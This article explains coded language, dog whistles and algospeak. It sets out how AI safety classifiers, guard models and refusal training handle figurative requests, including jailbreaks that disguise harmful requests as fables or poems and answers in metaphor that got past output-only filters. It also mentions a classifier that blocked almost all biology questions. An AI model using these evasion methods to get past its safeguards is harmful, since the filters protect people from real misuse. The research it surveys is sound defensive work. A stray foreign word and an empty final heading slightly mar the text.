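# Figurative and coded language and the limits of AI safety classifiers

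## What counts as coded or figurative language, and what do AI safety filters read?

Coded language is wording that conveys more to some listeners than to others. Figurative language, such as metaphor and allegory, means something other than its literal meaning. People use both for tact, humour, privacy and art, and some people use them to get a message past someone monitoring for it, such as a censor, an employer or a forum moderator. The monitor is now often software. Social media platforms scan posts for banned content, and companies that run AI chatbots scan requests and answers for help with weapons, fraud or hacking.

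A chatbot may decline a request written in plain prose but wrongly answer the same request rewritten as a poem or a story. Researchers study whether the safety decision stays the same when a text is reworded without changing its meaning.

### Kinds of indirect wording

A dog whistle is an expression that most listeners take literally but that carries a second message to an in-group. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), a paper on detecting new dog whistles, traces the name to the ultrasonic whistle that dogs can hear and people cannot. In politics, the second message is usually one that could harm the speaker if stated openly. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) describes how a speaker who is challenged can claim to have meant only the literal words. Dog whistles can also serve harmless purposes. In mid-twentieth-century America, a gay man could find out whether a stranger was also gay by asking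 if he was "a friend of Dorothy", which outsiders would take as a question about a woman called Dorothy.

A euphemism is a milder or indirect term used in place of one that is taboo, banned or monitored, such as "passed away" for "died". Fluent speakers understand what it means. Algospeak (from "algorithm" and "speak") is wording that people change to avoid detection by automated moderation while keeping a post understandable to readers. In an example from *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), some TikTok users write "le$bean" for "lesbian" because they worry that the platform will suppress posts containing the ordinary word.

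A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as when someone says that a firm struggling to repay its loans is "drowning in debt". An allegory does this throughout a whole narrative. George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, for example, recounts the Russian Revolution as a story about pigs. A coded register is a manner of speaking, with its own vocabulary, that a group shares and outsiders only partly understand. When a cook shouts "eighty-six the salmon", the kitchen staff understand that the salmon has run out.

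These categories overlap, and the boundaries between them are loose. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as itself a register, in which speakers alter spelling, sound, word choice, syntax or symbols while keeping the meaning recoverable for their audience. A euphemism becomes algospeak when someone chooses it to avoid a filter.

These forms of language differ from ciphers, which transform text by a fixed rule that ignores meaning, so anyone with the key can recover the original exactly. Coded language has no such key. Listeners infer the meaning from context, shared knowledge and a guess at the speaker's intention, so two listeners may understand it differently. Fillies and colleagues call algospeak an inversion of classical cryptography because it keeps machines, rather than human eavesdroppers, from understanding a message, while people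 can still read it.

Ciphertext looks odd, so developers can train a classifier to block scrambled strings without teaching it to decode them. A well-written allegory, however, makes complete and innocent sense when read literally, and a filter that blocked every text with a possible second meaning would block a good part of literature. Respellings like "le$bean" fall somewhere between the two.

### The path of a request through a chatbot

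A user who wants to get into somebody else's email account might ask a chatbot for help through a fable about a fox and a locked henhouse. Companies handle such requests differently, but the outline is fairly standard. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, says the available protections include human feedback in training, filtering of users' instructions and separate AI systems that detect attacks. It also warns that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's layers of protection as trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection.

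The fable first reaches an input filter. This is a safety classifier, a model or rule set separate from the chatbot that labels text as allowed or disallowed. Many classifiers are guard models, which are language models that do only this job. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built theirs at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They wrote a "constitution" of permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. An input filter may read more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The chatbot hasn't answered yet, so the input filter has to judge the fable as written.

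Running a large classifier on all traffic is expensive, so some companies use a cheaper one to decide which conversations the large one checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that first determines whether a conversation touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. Only flagged conversations go on to a slower reasoning model, which checks the response against a taxonomy of threats. If the fast classifier detects only a story about a fox and a henhouse in a figurative request, the reasoning model never checks the response.

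The chatbot's own model then receives the fable and the rest of the conversation. Refusal training has taught it to decline harmful requests. The same network interprets the fable and writes the reply, so refusing is not a separate step. The reply could be a refusal, or it could be general advice on account security that leaves out anything a thief could use. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it not to give.

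The output filter reads the answer, often while the model is still producing it. The version that Sharma and colleagues built estimates at every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer once that score passes a set level. The output filter has a big advantage over the input filter because plain instructions look much the same however strangely somebody asked for them.

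That advantage disappears if the answer is also written in the fable's terms. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past an output-only filter with answers, including metaphors and riddles, that made little sense without the question. Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then paid people to attack both designs. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of filters and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. This is weak evidence about metaphor in particular, because the second rate rests on only two vulnerabilities and the attackers could use any method. Still, the case for reading the request and answer together seems strong.

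Some newer filters monitor the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, instead of the text. OpenAI's system card describes classifiers of this kind. A suspicious pattern pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. Such a filter might, in principle, detect how the model has interpreted the fable even when the wording doesn't reveal its hidden meaning.

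The last stage is account-level review, which covers a user's behaviour over time. At OpenAI, accounts that cross certain risk thresholds go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human, which can lead to extra monitoring, tighter blocking or a ban. Forty attempts at the same request form a pattern even if each is worded differently, whereas a single fable means little. The review also affects the earlier stages, because OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, so two people who send identical words may get different decisions.

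### Refusals and classifier decisions

These stages are hard to tell apart from the outside. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for programmers, that a block by a classifier and a refusal by the model are both labelled "refusal" in what the programmer receives. A second field can name the classifier category responsible, but it is sometimes empty. In Anthropic's consumer products, a classifier decision may not look like a refusal, because the system can pass the request to a less capable model, which then answers it.

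Many researchers who study jailbreaks test only whether the model refuses a disguised request, then report the result as if it described a whole product, including its filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the filters too. They assembled 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, and ran ten published attacks against seven language models and six filters. Nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter.

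Two of their results on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, show how much an attack's success rate can differ between a model tested alone and one tested with a filter. An attack called Adaptive, which refines its prompts by algorithm, drew harmful answers for 97% of the test goals when the model was tested alone, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged all of those prompts at the input. ReNeLLM, the one of the two attacks with natural-looking wording, rewrites a request and nests it inside an innocuous scenario. It succeeded 90% of the time against the model alone, and the same filter missed 32% of cases at both input and output. That 32% includes cases where the model gave no harmful answer, so the end-to-end success rate was between 22% and 32%.

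Developers' own figures also need to be read with care, because some measure the model alone and others include its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that a Claude model refused 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra deliberately exclude the production classifiers. Without them, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

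OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two layers are less likely to fail together. If both had learned from the same plainly worded examples, one harmful request disguised as a well-made fable might get past both.

### Scores, thresholds and counts

A classifier usually starts by scoring how likely a text is to be disallowed, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer picks a threshold, and the system acts on any text that scores above it, either by blocking it or by sending it for further review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available guard model, suggests automatically blocking a prompt flagged as cyber abuse with high confidence, and sending a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

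The results that Xin and colleagues report for LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, make a convenient example. On their plain, undisguised prompts, the published rates work out to roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 400 | 17 | 417 |
| Harmless requests | 25 | 392 | 417 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter flags, here 400 of 417, or 96%. The 25 harmless requests in the flagged column are false positives, and the false positive rate is 25 of 417, or 6%.

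Recall means little without the false positive rate. PromptGuard, another of the six filters, flagged everything, so its recall and false positive rate were both 100%. Including it makes the finding that "at least one filter" catches nearly every attack less impressive. The finding still holds without PromptGuard, because OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, also caught almost everything, but o3 wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

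Even a 6% false positive rate would be unworkable in a product. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then among 100,000 requests LlamaGuard would catch 96 of the 100 harmful ones and flag about 6,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of its flags would be mistakes. Real traffic would produce fewer false flags, since Xin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless prompts close to harmful topics. Still, the number of mistaken flags is the reason deployed systems aim for much lower rates. The final system Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

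What a company's classifier blocks is partly a policy choice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that received an answer judged unsafe, so it depends heavily on how answers are judged. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) divides the usual judges into rules, such as searching the answer for stock refusal phrases, and language models that read the answer and decide. It argues that existing methods overstate success because irrelevant content can pass for a harmful answer. Figurative language makes this worse. If a chatbot replies to a sinister poem with a vague poem of its own, a phrase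 search would find no refusal and count the attack as successful.

Better judges follow written rules for such cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a fictional answer as compliance if it contains the harmful specifics, and an on-topic answer without them as a refusal. Other researchers may use different criteria, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) concludes that the choice of evaluator changes how strong an attack appears and how much a defence appears to help.

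Researchers can use these measures to test whether wording affects a decision. They put a plain prose request and a restyled version that asks for the same thing through the same stage, then compare the decisions. Stylistic robustness is how consistent those decisions stay when only the style changes. Restyling does not raise the attack success rate against a robust model or lower the recall of a robust classifier. A robust classifier also has a false positive rate no higher on harmless poems than on harmless prose.

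It is hard to change only the style of a request, because disguising it can also damage the content. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another. Both jailbreaks broke the question into scattered pieces and obscured the answer. Turning a question into verse is a milder change, so it may not reduce accuracy as much. But a test that counts a restyled request as answered also has to check whether the answer is still good.

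## How can the same words say different things to different listeners?

Two people who hear the same sentence can learn different things from it if only one of them knows who usually talks that way. In his 2003 State of the Union address, US President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard an ordinary line from a speech, but many evangelical Christians recognised a phrase from a hymn and could conclude that Bush was one of them.

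In *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology* (2019), the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain dog whistles by what listeners conclude about the speaker. In their theory, a listener who knows the phrase uses it to work out the speaker's persona, the social identity the speaker presents, and may then use that persona to recover a further meaning.

They distinguish two types of dog whistle in their theory, which they later expanded into a book, *Signaling Without Saying* (2024). An identifying dog whistle reveals only the persona, and they put Bush's phrase in this group. An enriching dog whistle also changes what the sentence claims. In a 2014 radio interview, the Republican congressman Paul Ryan lamented a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", of men not working. Some listeners took "inner cities" to mean African American neighbourhoods, so they heard a claim about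 Black men. Henderson and McCready argue that a listener is much more likely to reach that reading after deciding what sort of politician Ryan is.

Which type a phrase belongs to can depend on the listener. The philosopher Jennifer Saul reports in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (2018) that some American Christians took Bush's phrase to mean "the power of Christ", which would make it enriching. Others objected that this reading would be heretical.

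### A worked example

In slides for a talk on the same work, McCready (2020) models the listener with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(persona | phrase) ∝ P(persona) × P(phrase | persona)

For each persona, the listener multiplies an estimate of how common it is by how likely someone with that persona would be to use the phrase. Scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the listener's new estimates of how likely the speaker is to have each persona.

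Suppose that 5% of speakers belong to some group, and that 10% of members use a certain phrase in a given speech, compared with 1% of other people. Among 2,000 speakers, 10 of the 100 members and 19 of the 1,900 others use the phrase. Members therefore make up 10 of the 29 people who use it, so an informed listener who hears the phrase raises their estimate that the speaker is a member from 5% to about 34%.

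An uninformed listener assumes that members and non-members use the phrase equally often, so the phrase is no evidence either way and the listener's estimate stays at 5%. Both listeners reason correctly from what they believe about the phrase.

The starting estimate matters as much as the phrase. At a meeting where half the speakers are members, the same words would raise the informed listener's estimate that the speaker is a member to 91%.

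Henderson and McCready also model why a speaker would use coded language. The speaker gains when listeners who like the persona detect it and loses when listeners who dislike it detect it. A simplified version of their formula counts only the listeners' approval. Suppose the audience is a supporter, who values the speaker's membership at +1, and a critic, who values it at −2. The speaker's payoff is the sum of these values, each multiplied by that listener's estimate of the probability that the speaker is a member.

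| What the speaker does | Supporter's estimate | Critic's estimate | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the phrase | about 5% | about 5% | −0.05 |
| Uses it when only the supporter knows it | 34% | 5% | +0.24 |
| Uses it when both know it | 34% | 34% | −0.34 |
| Declares membership openly | 100% | 100% | −1.00 |

The dog whistle pays only while the critic doesn't know it.

### Whether the second meaning is in the words

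The philosopher Jason Stanley has argued that a word such as "welfare" carries a demeaning claim about Black people as part of its conventional meaning, in the background of whatever else the speaker is saying. Khoo (2017), in *Code words in political discourse*, tests this idea by looking for contradictions. "John stopped smoking" commits the speaker to the claim that John used to smoke, so anyone who adds that he never smoked contradicts themselves. But a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of them white, though the sentence may be false. Khoo concludes that "inner city" has no racial meaning, hidden or otherwise.

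In Khoo's view, listeners combine what a speaker says with what they already believe. If a politician says that a programme will mainly help people in the inner city, a listener who already believes that the inner city is mostly poor and African American will infer that the programme will mainly help poor African Americans, though the politician did not say this.

Khoo relies on a 2007 experiment by White, whose participants read a made-up news story in which a congressman defended food stamps. Depending on the version, the programme helped "African American", "inner city", "poor" or simply "American" families. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition only in the "inner city" version. This is evidence against treating the phrase as a plain substitute for "African American", because the two versions should then have had the same effect.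 Khoo's explanation is that "inner city" lets prejudiced readers give a non-racial reason for their opposition, even to themselves.

McCready objects that if beliefs about a place fully explained the coded message, any other name for the place should convey it too, and "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't. Khoo had anticipated this objection. People can hold different beliefs about one thing depending on how they think of it, like a man who treats a street as running east–west when he walks there and north–south when he arrives by train. The reply is coherent, but it makes the theory less simple, because the choice of phrase now matters beyond what the phrase refers to. That brings Khoo fairly close to Henderson and McCready. They hardly differ on dog whistles that identify the speaker as part of a group, since Khoo accepts that a listener may hold beliefs about who uses "wonder-working power"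 and infer from them that the speaker is a Christian.

Saul instead classifies dog whistles by whether the target audience notices them. The in-group recognises the code in an overt dog whistle, such as Bush's, while a covert one influences people who are unaware of it. Saul's evidence includes a survey experiment by Hurwitz and Peffley (2005), which asked people whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. With that wording, people's racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers. When the researchers changed "violent criminals" to "violent inner city criminals", racial conservatives became more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals less likely.

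Saul calls a covert dog whistle a "covert perlocutionary act", meaning that it is an attempt to affect an audience and, like a lie, fails if the audience recognises the intended effect. This is a problem for any theory in which the listener has to recognise something about the speaker. Henderson and McCready's model, in which listeners detect the speaker's persona, fits Bush and his evangelical listeners well, but a survey question hardly has a persona. Khoo's theory fits the survey case better because the inference can be unconscious. But the phrase may instead merely trigger an association with race, and Khoo concedes that the evidence can't yet separate the two explanations.

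### Plausible deniability

Barbara Lee, a Democratic congresswoman, called Ryan's remarks "a thinly veiled racial attack". Ryan answered that they had nothing to do with race and concerned poverty and family breakdown. Plausible deniability is a speaker's ability to give such a reply and be believed. It exists because some people sincerely use the same words literally. In the worked example, even the informed listener should think the speaker is about twice as likely to be an outsider as a member. Supporters can also deny the coded meaning. A voter who agrees with a coded racial appeal can say, and perhaps believe, that the real concern is crime or public spending.

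Unlike coded language, a slur doesn't let the speaker plausibly deny the attitude behind it. McCready points out that someone who calls Angela Merkel a "kraut" can't then coherently deny having anything against Germans. Someone who says a friend is "on welfare", by contrast, can easily deny having anything against social programmes.

The denial may also be true. Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate in 2016, complained about regulators tied to "big pharma", and people across the internet accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said that they work. McCready lists four possible personas, combining support for or opposition to vaccines with support for or opposition to corporations. The phrase rules out only the persona that supports both, so an ordinary critic of corporations would use it too.

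Some people pass on a dog whistle without knowing it. Anti-abortion campaigners often compare *Roe v. Wade* to Dred Scott, the 1857 Supreme Court ruling that Black people could not be US citizens, so their supporters hear a denunciation of Dred Scott as opposition to abortion. Saul describes left-wing politicians who don't know this and hear a conservative denounce Dred Scott. They might denounce it too, for fear of seeming soft on slavery, and so signal a position they don't hold. Khoo gives a similar example of a politician who mentions the inner city without knowing who lives there, but still prompts the same racial inference in the audience.

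These cases have the same words and effect as a deliberate dog whistle but lack the intent, so neither a transcript nor the audience's reaction can show what the speaker meant. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as the speaker's other statements, the choice of audience or a campaign's internal memos, and a classifier that reads a single post has almost none of it.

Fus-Holmedal (2026) notes in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability* that a dog whistle's success depends on the audience's biases and social and cultural background as well as on deniability.

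### A glossary of 340 dog whistles

Philosophers and linguists tend to argue over the same few dog whistles. For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a much larger set, a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with over 1,000 variant forms. They collected the entries from academic papers, journalism, blogs and community wikis, then used them to test GPT-3 and a toxicity scorer.

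Each entry in the glossary has labels for register, type and persona. Register separates formal or offline terms, which a mainstream politician might use ("family values"), from informal terms that began online ("cuckservative"). Persona is the in-group identity that the term signals. The most common personas are antisemitic, transphobic and racist, with more than 70 entries each. Others include religious and anti-vaccine personas.

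The types follow Henderson and McCready's distinction. Type I terms signal only a persona. They include emojis and other symbols, members' names for themselves, and references that require knowledge of the group's culture. Type II terms add something to the message. Some name a policy or a value, such as "law and order", and others stand in for a group of people. "Cosmopolitan", used to mean Jewish, relies on a stereotype, while "George Soros" can use one man to represent all Jews. White supremacists on the forum 4chan also replaced slurs with arbitrary words, which helped them get past moderation.

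An outsider who knows the stereotype might guess what "cosmopolitan" means, but could not guess the meaning of an arbitrary substitute. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the speaker makes a related distinction between "sense codes", which have a familiar innocent meaning, and "nonsense codes", which look meaningless to outsiders. The speaker argues that only sense codes can be used to recruit new members, because nonsense codes merely let insiders recognise one another.

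A glossary entry shows that somebody has identified a coded use of a term, sometimes with only a blog post as support. It doesn't show that any particular use is coded. Mendelsohn and colleagues faced this limit when they counted racial dog whistles in a century of speeches in the US Congress. Their search matched terms by spelling, so it couldn't separate a coded mention of "property rights" from a literal one. The totals still match what historians describe. Use of the terms began to rise after the Supreme Court ordered the racial integration of public schools in 1954, climbed until the 1990s and has stayed high since.

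### The life cycle of a dog whistle

The speeches also give a rough idea of when a phrase became a dog whistle. Mendelsohn and colleagues used voting records to score how conservative each term's speakers were. Use of "property rights" shifted towards more conservative speakers from the 1960s, but use of "welfare reform" didn't until the 1990s.

New dog whistles may spread from radical communities to more moderate ones. Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, in *Who leads?* (2025), compared two Swedish online forums, Flashback and Familjeliv. The use of dog whistles on Flashback, which has the stronger anti-immigrant undertone, preceded their use on Familjeliv, but not the reverse.

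*The utility of (political) dogwhistles* (2024) describes the rise and decline of a dogwhistle as governed by a trade-off between the benefit a user expects and the deniability of the hidden meaning. Wider use reaches more supporters, but it also gives critics more chances to learn the code.

The best-known decline is that of "Willie Horton". Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder in Massachusetts, escaped during a weekend release from prison, attacked a couple in their home and raped the woman. George H. W. Bush's 1988 presidential campaign used the case against his opponent, Michael Dukakis, who had supported the release programme as governor. The advertisement showed Horton's photograph and never mentioned race. Reporters replayed it repeatedly in stories about crime and negative campaigning, which spread it far beyond the small area where it first aired.

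Dukakis had been well ahead in the polls, and his lead collapsed. Then, in October, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the campaign's use of Horton racist. Many commentators dismissed the charge, but they discussed it widely, and Dukakis began to recover, though Bush still won. (*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* places the public criticism after the election. Khoo and Saul both place it during the campaign.)

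Polls move for many reasons, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Saul puts more weight on data analysed by the political scientist Tali Mendelberg. The more racially resentful voters saw the advertisement, the more likely they were to favour Bush, and this relationship began to weaken after Jackson spoke. Henderson and McCready's model would attribute the damage to critics learning the code, as in the third row of the table above. Mendelberg's data suggest that some of the target audience also stopped letting race guide their choice once it was discussed openly, as Saul's theory predicts.

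In Congress, the speakers who used Horton's name in 1988 were very conservative, but those who used it soon afterward were more liberal. Many of the later speakers were presumably citing the advertisement as an example of racist campaigning.

Exposure may not always work so well, because it depends on an audience that doesn't want to think of itself as racist. Saul adds that Donald Trump's rise made her much less sure that voters would reject a racial appeal they recognised.

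### Metaphor and allegory

The uninformed listener in the worked example can't work out the second message by reasoning alone, because that requires knowing how a particular group talks. Metaphor doesn't usually require such knowledge. Khoo gives an example from the television drama *The West Wing*, in which one character credits another with a "New York sense of humor" and means a Jewish one. New York has no obvious regional style of humour, and the person addressed is Jewish, so a listener can work out the meaning on the spot.

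Khoo also uses the difference to show that code words aren't metaphors. The congressman in White's news story plainly meant "inner-city families" literally, and the phrase still had its effect.

Allegory takes more work to interpret, but the same kind of work. Readers who know a little Russian history can match the pigs in *Animal Farm* to the Bolshevik leaders, and even those who don't can see a story about rulers who betray a revolution. Readers don't have to belong to a particular group to understand it, or to understand the fable in which a fox wants to get into a locked henhouse. Some allegories do depend on private references, which outsiders will miss just as they miss a dog whistle.

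A glossary can list a coded word like "cosmopolitan", but not a fable that someone has just made up from ordinary words. A reader with enough general knowledge can often understand the fable without a glossary.

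## How do social media users reword posts to avoid moderation?

People who reword a post to get past moderation usually change a letter, swap one word for another, or replace a word with an emoji, and they expect their readers to understand.

People used substitute words and altered spellings before moderation software existed. *Is social media censorship unaliving language*, an episode of a PBS linguistics series, points out that every language has taboo words and that people have long used euphemisms for death, sex and bodily functions. Early phone users dropped vowels from text messages to fit the character limit, and people on bulletin boards and in online games replaced letters with numbers in a style called leetspeak, partly to mock newcomers. Algospeak borrows many of these spellings. Journalists brought the word "algospeak" to wide attention in 2022, mostly in articles about TikTok,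 but Instagram users had already been using algospeak for years.

### Banned hashtags on Instagram

In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer published an exposé of "thinspiration" blogs on Tumblr, which glorified extreme thinness. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had announced plans to reduce content that promotes eating disorders. Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags and put warnings on others.

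Because the bans applied to particular tags, researchers could see what users did next. For *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) collected 2.5 million posts made in pro-eating-disorder communities on Instagram from 2011 to 2014. Users had respelled the moderated tags, as in the paper's title, and the respellings became more complex over time. Some changes were as small as adding a second "a" to the end of "#proana", short for "pro-anorexia", an example from *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018).

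Chancellor and colleagues also found that participation and support for eating disorders were 15–30% higher in the communities that used respelled tags, and that the content there was more toxic and more related to self-harm. The bans may have made these communities more extreme, or casual users may have drifted away when the old tags stopped working, while only the most committed looked for new ones. Comparing the two kinds of community can't separate these explanations, but in either case the bans didn't end the activity.

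Moderators can search for a respelled hashtag just as users can, and then ban it. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* describes how users then left out hashtags and other written clues altogether, so a text filter had nothing to match.

By 2026 some of the signalling had moved into pictures. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use deer and fawns to romanticise frailty and malnourishment. Some add an ordinary English word that regular viewers take as a request to post their height and weight in the comments. Users also still respell tags. The paper calls the problem "self-compounding", because users invent new terms each time platforms ban the old ones. Deer would be harder for Instagram to ban than a misspelling, because the ban would also affect many unrelated posts.

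### Homophones and coded terms on Chinese platforms

Chinese platforms remove political posts because the state requires them to. Many Mandarin words sound alike, so users can write a banned word with different characters and rely on readers to recognise the original from the sound. The best-known example is "river crab", which in Mandarin sounds almost the same as "harmony". The government had justified censorship as part of building a "harmonious society", so people joked that deleted posts had been "harmonised", and later used "river crab" in place of that word.

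In 2015 Chaya Hiruncharoenvate, Zhiyuan Lin and Eric Gilbert published an experiment on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They wrote a program that replaced censored keywords with homophones, and posted the results. The altered posts stayed up three times as long as the censored originals, and most of the native Chinese speakers who were shown them understood 99% of them. But the altered posts may still be removed eventually, and the program was designed to evade keyword matching, which is much easier to evade than a current language model.

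*When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examines videos on two Chinese platforms, Douyin (TikTok's sister app) and its competitor Kwai. The researchers labelled 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' real recommendation feeds and found 13 types of jargon in which innocent-looking terms stood for harmful behaviour. They describe the terms as stable euphemisms that the community recognises.

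That stability is a little surprising, since a term with a fixed meaning is easy to add to a blocklist. Perhaps the platforms hadn't noticed the terms, or had noticed them but didn't want to block ordinary words. The study can't measure how much the jargon helped videos get past moderation, because every video in a recommendation feed has already done so. The researchers would also need the videos that Douyin and Kwai removed, some of which may have used the same jargon.

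### What TikTok creators believe

In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used algospeak. To find them, the researchers collected 70 examples from news articles and social media posts, searched TikTok for videos that used them, and wrote to 198 of the videos' creators. The 19 who agreed lived in the United States, Britain and Canada and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, LGBTQ+ life, books, comedy and pole dancing. Most of the creators thought TikTok disliked some of their subjects even though its published rules allowed them.

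The creators worked out for themselves which words to avoid, by trial and error or by copying other creators, and a few studied the rules. One believed there was a secret list of unapproved words. Most concluded that TikTok scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords, so they disguised words mainly in writing and often said the real ones aloud. Those who suspected that TikTok also scanned the audio took further precautions. One sex educator, for example, whispered the word "vulva".

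Some creators added words instead of disguising them. People who appeared in revealing clothes wrote "fake body" on their videos, hoping the software would not classify them as nudity. The false caption was meant only for the classifier, since viewers could see that the body was real.

The creators' best evidence came from posting a video twice. One of them made educational videos about sexual assault and lost one, apparently for harassment, after writing out the word "harassment". The video stayed up when it was reposted with the word partly censored. A successful repost is only weak evidence that the word caused the removal. Suppose TikTok mistakenly removes 5% of videos on some subject at random. A creator who loses one, changes a word and reposts it will see the new version stay up 95% of the time, even though the change did nothing. If the word really was the cause, the new version will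 stay up nearly every time. The repost is almost as likely to stay up in either case, so by Bayes' rule a creator who started out 50% sure that the word was to blame should end up about 51% sure.

Reposting the video unchanged would be far more informative, because a banned word would get it removed again, while a random mistake probably wouldn't recur. But creators have good reason not to try this, since a second violation could put their account at risk.

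Most of the 19 described removals as random. One lost a mildly rude joke about the Bean, a sculpture in Chicago. They also disagreed about what was risky to post. A creator who discussed abortion rights openly was surprised to see others disguise the word and doubted that TikTok was checking for it.

The researchers found their interviewees by searching for algospeak, so the sample left out creators who write plainly and have no trouble with moderation. The interviews are good evidence of what the interviewees do and why, but they can't show whether algospeak helps them avoid moderation.

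Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who ran the interviews, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok soon learns to recognise coded spellings, such as "boobs" written with zeros, and users then move to new codes, images or gestures. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist who has studied the same behaviour, calls it "linguistic self-censorship" and told the Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's practices fall hardest on people who are already marginalised.

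### "Unalive", and what platforms are known to suppress

Social media users write "unalive" in place of words such as "kill", "die" and "suicide". The word has spread well beyond TikTok, and the technology writer Anil Dash has heard people say "he unalived himself" in conversation, where there is no algorithm to avoid. In *We are going to kill "unalive"*, Dash (2026) gives the usual explanation that platforms punish people for using the plain words, but he acknowledges that this may be only a perception and that nobody is willing to find out what happens to those who use them.

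Platforms are known to restrict some words. Instagram announced that it would act against pro-eating-disorder content, and anyone who searched for a banned tag could see that it returned no results. TikTok also blocks some searches. When the interviewers searched for their 70 examples in June 2022, three returned no videos and showed a reminder of the rules or a crisis line number. One was a respelling of "weed", and the other two were puns on "suicide". "Unalive" wasn't among the three, and the researchers found a video that used it to raise awareness of suicide.

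TikTok therefore recognised some codes for suicide in 2022 while letting people search for the most famous one. These searches are weaker evidence of how TikTok treated the plain word, because the researchers were looking up the codes, and a platform can block a search for a word without removing videos that contain it or showing them to fewer people.

Some documented suppression has nothing to do with particular words. TikTok has in the past limited the visibility of LGBTQ+, disabled and fat users whose videos broke no rules. Creators therefore have some reason to suspect hidden restrictions, but a restriction on certain people isn't evidence of a ban on the word "suicide".

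A platform's written rules are also a poor guide to what it removes. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracks far-right TikTok videos that use popular sounds and finds that very few of the videos or accounts later disappeared, even where the audio or text was openly hateful. The paper suggests that TikTok relies heavily on users to report violations, and an audience that enjoys a hateful video is unlikely to report it. Some of the creators in the interviews had also noticed uneven enforcement, including a sex educator whose diagram of a vulva was removed while explicit material stayed up.

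To test properly whether "unalive" helps videos avoid moderation, researchers would need to post many pairs of videos from similar accounts, with each pair differing only in whether it używa "unalive" or the plain word, and compare removals and views. Neither Dash nor the interviews offer such a comparison. Outsiders can collect some of the evidence. According to the digital rights group EFF, the European collective Tracking Exposed asked users to install browser plugins that recorded what platforms recommended to them. The collective aimed to replace the folk theories behind algospeak with data on what platforms promote and demote.

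Platforms usually reply that publishing how moderation works would help people evade it. EFF compares this to a boss who won't tell employees what their job is in case they trick him into thinking they do it well. The platforms' worry has some basis, since users respelled Instagram's banned tags as soon as they knew which ones were banned. But secrecy hasn't prevented evasion on TikTok, and it has led people to disguise words that may never have been at risk of moderation.

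A mistaken belief that a word is banned can last a long time. Someone who always writes "unalive" never sees what would have happened to a post that said "suicide", and newcomers who see everyone else write "unalive" take that as evidence of a ban. Dash points out that some people set filters to hide posts about death or assault, and those filters stop working when posters misspell the words.

### Far-right and antisemitic codes on TikTok

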